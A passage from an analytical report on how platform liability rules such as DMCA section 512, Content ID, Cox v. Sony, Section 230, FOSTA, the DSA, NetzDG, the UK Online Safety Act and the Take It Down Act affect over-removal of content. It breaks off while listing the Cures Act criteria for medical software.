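Counter-notices are supposed to correct these mistakes, but people rarely send them. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) review company reports in which counter-notices often amount to less than 1% of removals. That is well below most estimates of the share of faulty notices. Many people must therefore be accepting removals they could have reversed.

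In 2019, Jon Penney asked 1,296 people what they would do if they or a friend received a notice that their post had been removed. Only 34% said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. Women were less willing than men to do so, and people with strong privacy concerns were also less willing, which makes sense because a counter-notice discloses the sender's name and address. Many also said they would become more careful generally, and 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online.

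These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may be braver or lazier in practice. Another team in the Stanford survey studied real behavior by following nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts, and found that they posted 3.2% less after a copyright removal. In a French government survey from 2020, however, 58% of the people who had had an upload blocked said they had challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. Those rates are far above the ones in company reports. The French survey may have counted people who remembered and cared about a blocked upload, whereas companies count every removal, including posts that nobody missed.

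Fiala and Husovec suggest four reasons why users don't object when a company removes their posts. Users may think the post isn't worth the trouble, assume that the company and the complainant know the law better, expect the company to ignore the objection, or fear that the company will retaliate by showing their posts to fewer people. The remedy depends on which reason is the main one. For example, a simpler form would slightly help users who think objecting is too much trouble, but it wouldn't help those who expect to lose.

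Urban and colleagues proposed changing the statute to help people who object to takedowns. Complainants would have to swear that their whole claim is accurate, platforms could restore material without the ten-day wait, and victims of bogus notices could win damages more easily. They also wanted lower statutory damages, so that companies would risk less by leaving a disputed post up.

### From complaints to automatic matching

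Urban and colleagues found that many websites still receive few notices and have a person read each one. The largest platforms have gone well beyond what section 512 requires. The best-known example is YouTube's Content ID, which checks every upload against a library of music and video that copyright owners supply.

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The software reduces each recording in its library to an acoustic fingerprint and compares uploads with it. If the recordings don't match, it compares the melodies, which can catch a cover version. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience, or sends its advertising revenue to the copyright owner, depending on what the owner chose in advance. Owners choose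 the revenue more than 90% of the time, and YouTube had paid them over $12 billion by the end of 2024.

With Content ID, YouTube no longer has to choose between risking liability and losing advertising revenue. It can keep the video online, satisfy the copyright owner and still earn something. If a claim is mistaken, the uploader loses the revenue.

Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of the roughly 2.5 billion claims that YouTube processed in 2025. They won 67% of those disputes, or about 8.5 million. Their success rate was 60% in early 2021 and just over 65% in 2024.

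Neither percentage measures accuracy. YouTube has cited the low dispute rate as a good sign, but an uploader who doesn't know the rules, or earns three dollars from a video, won't dispute a claim even if it's wrong. The 67% is also misleading, because uploaders win by default if the copyright owner doesn't reply within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 successful disputes, 21 of which were won that way. Surprisingly, uploaders were about twice as likely to dispute a claim made by a person as one made by the software, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

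In a preliminary draft paper, Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID by uploading music whose legal status they knew. The system was generally good at recognizing a piece of music but much worse at identifying who, if anyone, had the right to claim it. Nearly half of the uploads that should have drawn no claim drew one. These were old classical compositions in recordings that YouTube's own rules exclude from the system, so they are a hard test, and the rate for ordinary videos is probably far lower. The mistaken claims occurred because YouTube doesn't ask copyright owners when their rights expire, and relies on them to update their entries and on uploaders to complain.

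The system also missed protected music, flagging about 90% of recordings from the three major record companies and about 50% of those from other labels. YouTube limits direct access to owners with large catalogs, and only 7,626 organizations had it in 2025. Some small labels take part through a paid intermediary, and others may have decided it isn't worth the fee, so we can't tell from the gap how many labels those limits exclude. Still, a platform that does more than its shield requires will naturally do the most for the people most able to sue it.

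### An experiment with a paid outside appeal

Fiala and Husovec also tested a way of making companies pay for wrongful removals as well as for wrongly keeping posts. They recruited 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and paired them. One student in each pair played a platform, and the other played a user whose content had drawn a complaint. The instructions didn't mention platforms or copyright.

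In each round, the platform player had 15 seconds to look at a maze and say whether it could be solved. "Yes" meant removing the content and "no" meant keeping it. Half the mazes could be solved, so half the complaints were justified. The user had 30 seconds with the same maze, since people usually know their own work better than a platform does.

Both players started a round with 10 tokens, and a removal cost the user 4 of them, whether or not it was correct. Wrongly keeping content cost the platform nothing at first. But after every five rounds, the platform could lose everything it had earned in them, and each such mistake raised the chance of this by ten percentage points. Wrongful removal carried no such risk. The user could pay 2 tokens to object, which cost the platform 1 token unless it reversed its decision. Only a quarter of objections reached the platform, to imitate companies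 that ignore complaints, and the platform could then change its decision.

Everyone played 15 rounds like this, trading roles every five. About half the pairs then played 15 more rounds under the same rules. In the other pairs, a user whose objection failed could now pay 5 tokens to appeal to a referee, which the experimenters had programmed to always be right. Users who won got 8 tokens back and had the removal reversed, at the platform's expense, but those who lost got nothing back, which discouraged frivolous appeals.

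Without the appeal, players learned to behave like real platforms and users. The platforms' error rate rose from 28% in the first half to 42% in the second, because they increasingly removed content when they were unsure. Users increasingly gave up, objecting to 20% of removals in the first half and 12% in the second.

| Last 15 rounds | Without outside appeal | With outside appeal |
|---|---|---|
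| Platform's first answer: wrongful removal | 30% of cases | 19% of cases |
| Platform's first answer: wrongly kept | 12% of cases | 18% of cases |
| Removals that users objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcome correct | 58% of cases | 75% of cases |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| User's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

When users could appeal, the share of lawful content that platforms initially removed fell from about 57% to 37%. Users appealed 90 of the 97 times they could and won 58 of those appeals. The two players' combined earnings hardly changed, so the appeal mostly moved money from platforms to users.

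Much of the improvement in final outcomes came from a referee who couldn't make mistakes. The platforms' own first answers did not become significantly more accurate overall. They removed less lawful content but kept more unlawful content. The threat of an appeal improved their accuracy on easy mazes from 61% to 74%, but made no difference on hard ones (56% and 55%), presumably because players couldn't solve those in 15 seconds with or without the threat. Real platforms could buy more time or better reviewers, which the rules of the game didn't allow.

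The game also did not include anyone harmed by the unlawful content that platforms kept. Fiala and Husovec warn that penalizing platforms too heavily for losing appeals could make them keep almost everything. Their result supports the modest conclusion that people will contest wrongful removals if they expect to win and get their money back. The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives users a similar right to an outside appeal.

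### Cox

The cable company Cox Communications met the repeat-infringer condition only on paper. In the early 2010s the firm Rightscorp, working for the music company BMG, detected Cox subscribers sharing songs and sent Cox notices about them. BMG put the number of notices at 2.5 million, according to the trial court's opinion in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Enterprises, Inc.* Cox deleted the notices unread, objecting that they contained demands for money.

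Cox had a policy that escalated from warnings to suspensions over thirteen notices, after which Cox would consider closing the account. But in internal emails, managers told staff to reconnect customers soon after cutting them off, so that Cox would keep their subscription fees. Later, Cox mostly stopped closing accounts. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, ruled that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and could not use the shield. The court ordered a new trial on other grounds, and the companies settled.

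Cox would have qualified for the safe harbor if section 512 had required only a written policy. Because the section requires companies to "reasonably implement" the policy, the court could compare it with what Cox's employees did. The court could make this comparison only because BMG had sued and obtained the emails. For years before that, Cox had behaved as though it had the shield, and no official had checked.

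Sony and other music companies sued in 2018 over the same period. They relied on more than 163,000 notices and argued that Cox kept known infringers for their fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay, as Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts. Cox had already lost the shield, and in 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works. The Fourth Circuit later threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. Lower courts had long held that a company was responsible if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Fourth Circuit thought that continuing to supply internet access to a known infringer was enough.

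On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing either that the company encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to it. Cox had done neither, and knowing what some subscribers were doing was not enough to make it liable.

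Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but for a narrower reason. The notices identified an internet connection, which a whole household might share, so nobody could show that Cox meant to help a particular infringer. She objected that the majority's broader rule would remove providers' reason to seek the protection of section 512, which Congress offered in return for reasonable steps against infringement. Providers wanted that protection only because they could otherwise be liable, and under the new rule, she wrote, they "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability". A provider that closes a customer's account would then lose a monthly fee and gain nothing. According to the Mass Law Blog, Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the shield would no longer "do anything at all" under such a rule.

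Thomas replied that section 512 only creates defenses and so can't determine who is liable in the first place. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) defends this view, arguing that Congress wrote the shield to give companies some certainty while courts worked out the law, and that the statute expressly preserves other defenses for companies that fail to qualify. On this view, the shield has served its purpose now that courts have worked out the law for internet providers. This is a good argument about what the statute means, but it doesn't address Sotomayor's point about incentives.

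Her prediction is less likely to hold for websites that host uploads. They can still be vicariously liable if they profit directly from infringement they could stop, even if they don't know about it. Cox avoided this liability because it charged a flat fee whatever its subscribers did, but a site that draws viewers with pirated videos may not. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) mostly expected large platforms to keep acting on notices, partly because of this liability and partly because they do business with the entertainment industry. The record companies' trade group called the decision narrow, saying it covers only companies that don't host or distribute infringing material themselves. But Thomas's opinion doesn't make that distinction, and Cotropia and Gibson expect platforms to argue that they lacked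 intent even after receiving a specific notice.

*Cox* had an immediate effect on other lawsuits. Within a month, the record companies had permanently dropped their cases against the internet providers Verizon and Altice, in which they had sought more than $2.6 billion and $1.6 billion, and the Supreme Court had set aside a $46.7 million verdict against another provider, Grande (TorrentFreak, *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon*). The social network X cited *Cox* within days in a dispute with music publishers. The provider RCN has since asked a court to dismiss what it describes as the last case of this kind from the major labels (Van der Sar, *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*).

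No one yet knows whether providers now close fewer accounts. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, insists that the ruling was not an instruction to ignore infringement. Bercu is a senior vice president of USTelecom, the broadband industry's trade group, and the article is a legal argument, not evidence of what the group's members do. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress investigate whether companies are abandoning the safe harbor's conditions, and notes that Congress could make some of those conditions mandatory. The obvious test would be to compare how many accounts each provider closed for infringement before and after March 2026, but section 512 never required providers to publish those numbers.

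## What did liability rules for online platforms do?

Section 512 shields a website from copyright claims only if the website meets several conditions. For most other claims about users' posts, such as defamation or invasion of privacy, American websites rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which requires almost nothing of them. Legislatures have since tried various rules that fall between those two. Several impose duties backed by fines instead of offering a shield from lawsuits, but the incentive is similar, because a platform that complies avoids the fines.

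| Rule | What the platform must do | What it risks otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Almost nothing | Not applicable |
| EU hosting rule (2000) | Remove illegal content once it knows about it | Liability for that content |
| NetzDG (Germany, 2017) | Handle complaints properly and within set times | Fines of up to €50 million |
| FOSTA (US, 2018) | Avoid knowingly assisting sex trafficking or intentionally promoting prostitution | Lawsuits and prosecution |
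| Online Safety Act (UK, 2023) | Follow the regulator's codes or meet its duties another way | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is more |
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |

### Section 230 and the platforms that ignored complaints

Congress passed Section 230 because two court rulings had made not moderating the safest policy for online platforms. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe wasn't responsible for a defamatory newsletter on one of its forums, because it didn't review what appeared there and hadn't known about the newsletter. In 1995 a New York court held that CompuServe's rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's post about a brokerage firm, because Prodigy screened posts and so resembled a publisher. Section 230 protects platforms both when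 they leave users' posts up and when they remove objectionable material in good faith.

Section 230's protection for leaving posts up has no good-faith condition. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) arose after someone posted ads on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaints. It reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, platforms would remove whatever anybody complained about.

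Other courts followed, and the shield came to cover some unsympathetic companies. *The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017) lists several. Trafficking victims sued Backpage, a classified-ads site that they said carried 80% of online advertising for illegal commercial sex in the United States. They had evidence that it stripped identifying data from photographs and removed posts that discouraged trafficking. A federal appeals court called their case persuasive but still ruled for Backpage. In another suit, a man alleged that the dating app Grindr had ignored more than fifty reports about someone impersonating him. The impersonator told other users that the man was interested in rape, and hundreds of strangers turned up at the man's home and workplace.

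But Section 230 also covered Twitter, which removed almost 377,000 pro-terrorism accounts in the second half of 2016. An unconditional shield lets a platform decide on commercial grounds whether to moderate, and advertisers presumably care more about terrorist propaganda than about one man's harassment.

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) shows how much difference a condition on a liability shield can make. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist, then reported them to X while posing as the people depicted. They reported half as copyright infringement, so X risked losing its Section 512 shield if it ignored them, and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity, which X could ignore at little legal risk. X removed every image reported for copyright within 25 hours, according to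 Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. It removed none of the others in three weeks.

The experiment covers only one platform, but a difference of 25 removals to none is too large to be chance. The removals also suggest a flaw in Section 512. American law generally doesn't recognize copyright in an image made entirely by AI, so X may well have removed all 25 images in response to invalid claims.

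### The proposal to require reasonable steps

Citron and Wittes wanted to keep the shield but make it conditional. They first asked courts to reserve it for platforms that make good-faith efforts against abuse, even if those efforts are careless. If the courts refused, they wanted Congress to protect only a platform that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". A platform that failed this test would have to defend the case on its merits, like any other business, but wouldn't automatically be liable.

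They expected Twitter to pass, because it was working to remove terrorist accounts and nobody could expect it to catch them all at once. They expected Omegle to fail. Omegle connected strangers at random for video chats, and warned its users that sexual predators were among them. (It closed in 2023 as part of a settlement with a woman whom it had matched, at age 11, with a man who went on to abuse her. A federal court in Oregon had held that Section 230 didn't cover her claim, because the claim concerned Omegle's design.)

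It is unclear what has to be reasonable. Citron and Wittes's proposed wording refers to unlawful uses of the service in general, so a platform with a good moderation system would keep its shield even for a terrible post that it wrongly left up. When they answer their critics, though, they describe the test as reasonable steps against the illegality the plaintiff complains about. In that version, each case would depend on its own facts, and the dispute over the shield would look much like an ordinary negligence trial. Citron (2023) acknowledged that the 2017 article had not explained how reasonableness would work in practice.

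A judge can rarely decide what was reasonable without evidence, so platforms would lose many early dismissals under a reasonableness test. A Senate proposal from the Office of Senator Warner would go further by making Section 230 an affirmative defense. The Cato Institute (2021) objects to negligence standards in general, arguing that people depend on widely available platforms to exercise their right to free speech. Citron and Wittes reply that harassment also silences people, since victims close their accounts and stop writing. Both arguments are probably right. The number of people a reasonableness test would silence depends on how cautious it would make platforms, which nobody has been able to observe because Congress never adopted the test.

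### FOSTA

Congress instead removed the shield for one kind of harm. FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017, became law in April 2018. It opened platforms to civil suits and state prosecutions for involvement in sex trafficking. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. FOSTA didn't list any precautions that would protect a platform from liability.

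Platforms reacted before the bill became law. Within two days of the Senate vote in March 2018, Craigslist closed its entire personals section in the United States, including the parts for finding friends or a spouse, saying it couldn't risk its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts and "sugar dating", in which one partner supports the other financially. Pounced.org, a small personals site for fans of animal costumes, shut down. Tinder and the other large dating apps stayed open, although traffickers can use those too. The removal inequality would predict this pattern. Craigslist's personals were free, so it lost little revenue by closing them, while a dating app that removed its personal ads would have no service left to offer.

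Courts later read FOSTA more narrowly than these companies had feared. In 2022, four years after Craigslist removed its personals section, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a case against Reddit. It held that a victim must show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, not just that it ignored the trafficking.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed FOSTA's use after three years. Its report, *Sex Trafficking* (2021), found that federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime and that no victim had received damages or restitution under it. One person had sued, but the court had dismissed the case. Prosecutors told the GAO that the law was new and that older laws worked well. That seems fair, since they had brought at least ten other cases against such platforms since 2014, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering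 laws, and had seized Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA.

That timing makes FOSTA's effect hard to test, and the GAO says nobody can separate it from the effect of the Backpage seizure. After April 2018, many platforms that advertised commercial sex moved abroad, mainly to Europe, and buyers and sellers spread across review boards, sugar-dating sites and social media. Investigators found it harder to collect tips and evidence. A similar shift had happened before, though, when Craigslist removed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general and the trade moved to Backpage.

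The single prosecution doesn't show that FOSTA failed, though Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) describes how critics took the GAO's findings as proof that it had. A law can deter people without anyone being prosecuted, and the closures show that FOSTA frightened companies. The evidence on whether anyone became safer is poor. In a 2020 survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about a third of the people who worked online reported more violence from clients after the changes, and over 70% reported less stable incomes. The group surveyed fewer than 150 people, who chose to take part, and it was campaigning against the law.

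Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp used a stronger method in *Craigslist Reduced Violence Against Women* (2019). They compared cities before and after Craigslist opened its erotic services section, and estimated that the section cut murders of women by 10% to 17%. They suggest that it let sex workers screen clients and work indoors. An effect that large is hard to believe, because sex workers make up only a small share of murdered women. The study also measured the effect of the section opening years before FOSTA, not the effect of FOSTA itself. Still, both studies point toward harm, and no comparable study has shown that FOSTA reduced trafficking.

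### Protected until somebody complains

The European Union chose a middle course in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it learns of the content. The rule covers all illegal content, including defamation, hate speech and copyright infringement. Member states can't require platforms to monitor everything users post.

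The directive set out no procedure for complaints. A Dutch or British host had to judge for itself whether a complaint gave it knowledge of illegal material. It could be liable if it wrongly kept the material, but usually faced no consequences if it wrongly removed it. The experiments in which Dutch and British hosts removed nineteenth-century essays took place under the directive.

India adopted a harsher version in 2011. To keep its protection, a company had to act within 36 hours of a complaint about content in any of many categories, including "disparaging" and "grossly harmful" material. That year Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven companies for the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore. Six removed more than the law required. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society survey notes that they acted even on clearly invalid legal claims. The sample is tiny,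 but because the complaints were deliberately flawed, there is no dispute that the removals were unjustified.

In 2015 India's Supreme Court effectively ended the system that Dara had tested. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, it held that a platform has the relevant knowledge only when it receives a court order or an official government notice. After that, a letter from a private person could no longer remove a company's liability shield, and even people with real grievances had to get an order first.

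The EU kept its hosting rule but added a procedure for complaints. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, a complaint must explain why the content is illegal and where it is. The complaint gives the platform legal knowledge only if a careful reviewer could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, so a vague or doubtful complaint doesn't put the platform's protection at risk. Nor does a platform lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, the problem Prodigy faced in 1995.

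A platform that removes a post must tell the user why. On all but the smallest platforms, the user then has six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision to software alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body. The platform usually pays the body's fees but doesn't have to accept its decision. Platforms must also temporarily stop handling complaints from anyone who often sends obviously unfounded ones. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess the risks they create, including risks to free expression, and pay for an outside audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

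The DSA's preamble states that these duties are independent of liability, so a platform that explains its removals badly can be fined but keeps its shield against suits over content it didn't know about. Courts therefore don't have to decide in every defamation case whether the platform's complaints system was good enough. But victims can't defeat the shield by showing that the system was bad, and have to rely on regulators to enforce the duties.

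Early results from the appeals bodies suggest that platforms make many mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube among others, reported in 2025 that it had ruled against the platform in over three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. Many of those rulings were defaults, issued because the platform hadn't supplied the content in question. The figure therefore has the same defect as YouTube's 67%, and it covers only cases that people appealed. Platforms also send explanations of their removals to a public database, where nearly all the entries cite the platform's own rules rather than the law, so a reform aimed only at legal complaints would miss most of what platforms remove.

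### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is the law that people most expected to cause over-removal. From January 2018 until the DSA replaced most of it in 2024, large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and generally had seven days for other unlawful posts. The law covered about twenty existing crimes, including incitement to hatred and some kinds of insult. It imposed no penalty for removing a lawful post. Days after it took effect, Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* over a parody of a far-right politician.

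In the first half of 2018, the large platforms rejected most of the complaints they received under Germany's NetzDG law. Facebook removed 21% of the content reported to it under the law, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. Echikson and Knodt concluded in *Germany's NetzDG* (2018) that the law had not pushed the companies into deleting reported content before reviewing it, but they were unsure whether it had done much to reduce hate speech.

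Those percentages are not error rates, because a platform that removed 27% of reported posts might still have removed many lawful ones if most of the complaints were worthless. Facebook's figure is especially unreliable because the company put its NetzDG form where few people found it. Facebook listed complaints about only 1,704 items in six months, compared with more than 200,000 each for YouTube and Twitter, and in 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for leaving complaints out of its report. The platforms also checked reported posts against their own global rules first. If NetzDG made them apply those rules more strictly, the extra removals wouldn't be counted as removals under the law.

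Andres and Slivko looked for such a wider effect in *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021) by comparing tweets from followers of far-right parties in Germany with tweets from similar users in Austria, which had no such law at the time. After NetzDG, the German users posted less hateful tweets about migration, but their tweets about other topics and their general style didn't change. A law that frightened people into silence would probably have affected more than one topic. However, the comparison can't show whether the missing tweets about migration were unlawful, and plenty of hateful speech is legal in Germany.

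The strongest evidence on the other side comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank. In 2024 it had lawyers assess comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Depending on the country and the platform, between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, and the German figures were the highest. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The share was also above 90% in Sweden, which had no equivalent of NetzDG. The study shows that much lawful speech disappears from social media, but it gives little reason to blame NetzDG.

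### The British codes of practice

Under the reasonableness test proposed for Section 230, a platform would have to guess what a court would accept. Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) deals with this by having a regulator, Ofcom, publish codes of measures for meeting the act's broad duties, such as limiting illegal content and protecting children. Under section 49, a provider that carries out the measures recommended for a duty is treated as complying with it. A provider can use other methods, but it then has to keep records and show that they work.

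Section 49 protects a provider from Ofcom's penalties, but not from private lawsuits. The act doesn't let users sue over a breach of its duties, but it doesn't take away the claims they already had. If the parents of a dead child sued a platform for negligence, the platform could use the fact that it followed the codes as evidence that it had been careful, but it could not use section 49 to have the case thrown out.

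Campaigners such as the Online Safety Act Network and the Molly Rose Foundation argue that section 49 lets platforms treat the minimum as all they have to do. If a platform's risk assessment shows that strangers are using its group chats to encourage self-harm, but the codes contain no measure for group chats, the platform can follow the codes, do nothing about the chats, and still count as compliant with the relevant duty. It could even drop a precaution it already takes if the codes don't include it. Ofcom wants evidence that a measure works before recommending it, so the codes tend to contain what large companies were already doing, and they can't address new dangers until the next edition.

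Ofcom can fairly defend the codes as a first version, to which it proposed additions in June 2025, and as a way for a small company with no lawyers to know what is enough. But neither defence gives a platform any reason to do more than the current codes require. Section 49 does not affect private suits, which could in principle provide that reason, much as they do in Shavell's model. In practice, few British users have won damages from a platform over harmful content, so platforms have less reason to exceed the codes than they would in California.

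Despite this certainty, some volunteer-run websites, including a forum for hamster owners, announced that they would close rather than do the paperwork. Like Craigslist's personals, these sites earned their owners little or nothing.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an intimate image

The U.S. Take It Down Act (*Public Law 119-12*) deals with the gap that the X experiment exposed. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove an intimate image, including one generated by AI, within 48 hours if the person depicted reports that it was published without consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these requirements.

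The person making the request must sign it, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual. Unlike a copyright complainant, they don't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury. The act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right to have it restored. A platform that removes a lawful image is immune from any claim over the removal if it acted in good faith and the circumstances made the image look unlawful. The act therefore has its own conditional liability shield, which protects platforms only when they remove content.

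The removal inequality shows roughly how strong the pressure to remove posts could be. If a lawful post is worth $5 to the platform and keeping an unlawful one costs the full $53,088, the platform should remove anything with more than about a 1-in-10,600 chance of being unlawful. The pressure is weaker in practice, because the act penalizes only a failure to "reasonably comply" and the FTC won't find every failure. If the FTC penalized one failure in a thousand, the threshold would be almost 9%. The pressure therefore depends heavily on how the FTC enforces the act, and the critics distrust the FTC. Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn warns that the FTC's current leaders have campaigned against pornography and LGBTQ content, and recalls that President Trump promised to use the act against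 unflattering material about himself.

Some over-removal may be worth accepting here. A false request might permanently remove somebody's lawful photograph, but a delay in removing an abusive image lets strangers copy it, and the victim may never regain control of it. Pfefferkorn, who has studied "nudify" apps, also thinks the act could do a lot of good, because victims fear that anyone who looks them up will find the images. Li, who led the X experiment, thinks legal pressure is the part that could work. But she notes that victims must still search for the images themselves and start again whenever one reappears on another site.

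There is little early experience to report. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to major platforms, including Meta, Reddit and Snapchat, to remind them of their duties (FTC, 2026). The FTC also warned twelve companies that offer nudify tools. X introduced a 48-hour reporting tool, according to The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*, so the law has at least formally changed what X's users can do. In September the FTC was still asking the public, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the deadline.

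None of this shows how many images platforms have removed or how many of those were lawful, and the act doesn't require platforms to publish the numbers. Pfefferkorn has asked them to publish the figures voluntarily, including how many requests they reject and how many removals they reverse. Repeating the X experiment would be quicker. Researchers could also request the removal of lawful images, with the consent of the people in them, and record whether platforms remove them.

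### Why some rules led to over-removal

India and Germany differed most clearly in the consequences of a single wrong refusal to remove content. An Indian company that rejected a valid complaint could lose its liability shield for that item. Germany's NetzDG imposed fines for systematic failures, so a reviewer who kept one borderline post did not expose the platform to a €50 million fine. France's parliament passed a law in 2020 that would have punished platforms for the first hateful post they failed to remove within 24 hours. The Constitutional Council struck it down before it took effect, partly because such a penalty would encourage platforms to remove lawful posts. The Take It Down Act is closer to the French law than to the German one because its penalties also apply per violation.

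Who decides that a refusal was wrong, and when, also matters. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask Google to remove outdated or irrelevant pages from searches for their names. Google has refused roughly half of these requests. People it turns down can complain to a data protection authority, but the Stanford survey cites reports that few do, and that the authorities often side with Google. So a refusal usually has no consequences for Google before an official decision. Unlike a small host, Google also has lawyers to read the requests and a commercial interest in complete search results.

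NetzDG didn't make wrongful removal expensive for platforms, but German users could do so by suing for breach of contract. From 2018, some courts ordered Facebook to restore users' posts. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court ruled that Facebook had to tell users about a removal and consider their side before blocking their accounts. American users have almost no such claim, because Section 230 protects most decisions to remove a post and the Take It Down Act adds another immunity.

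Part of the contrast may come from how researchers looked for over-removal. In India and the Netherlands, they sent complaints they knew were baseless. In Germany, they mostly counted how often platforms removed content after complaints of unknown quality. Nobody has sent Facebook fake NetzDG complaints. If someone had, Facebook might have done no better than the seven companies Dara tested.

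## What did the legal boundaries for medical software do?

A company that makes health software can often settle its legal position in advance by choosing what the software does and what to claim about it, whereas online platforms keep or lose their protection depending on how they handle particular posts. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates device makers and requires many of them to get permission before selling and to report injuries afterwards.

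Software outside the definition is not subject to those duties, but its maker can still be sued. The companies that avoid regulation are usually not the ones protected from lawsuits.

### Who escapes lawsuits

Companies get the strongest protection from lawsuits over the products the FDA has examined most closely. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. Riegel sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours. The Supreme Court ruled against Riegel in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Congress had barred states from setting device requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Court held that a damages award would amount to such a requirement.

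In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), by contrast, the Court let a woman sue over a faulty pacemaker part. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through a less demanding process, called 510(k) clearance, in which it checks only whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That review took about 20 hours on average. The Court reasoned that a finding of equivalence sets no federal safety standard that a state claim could contradict.

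| Position of the software | What the FDA reviews before sale | Can injured people sue under state law? |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | Nothing | Yes |
| Device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules | Nothing | Yes |
| Device with 510(k) clearance | Similarity to an existing device | Mostly yes (*Lohr*) |
| New kind of device with "De Novo" authorization | Safety and effectiveness of a low- or moderate-risk device | The Supreme Court hasn't decided |
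| Device with premarket approval | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Mostly no, unless the company broke the FDA's requirements (*Riegel*) |

*Riegel* comes close to what Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend, because the regulator learns a great deal before the company gets its protection. Its weak point is that the government alone has to catch false applications, because the Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that patients can't sue a company for deceiving the FDA.

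*Riegel* does not shield a general chatbot or wellness app from state liability, because Congress displaced state requirements only for devices. Troutman's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, written for companies that sell wellness trackers, warns that products outside FDA regulation still carry other legal risks. Staying outside FDA regulation saves a company the cost of clinical trials and FDA review, but it does not change the company's background liability or whatever incentive that liability gives it to prevent injuries.

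### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act (2016) took some software that advises doctors out of the device definition. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, lab results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
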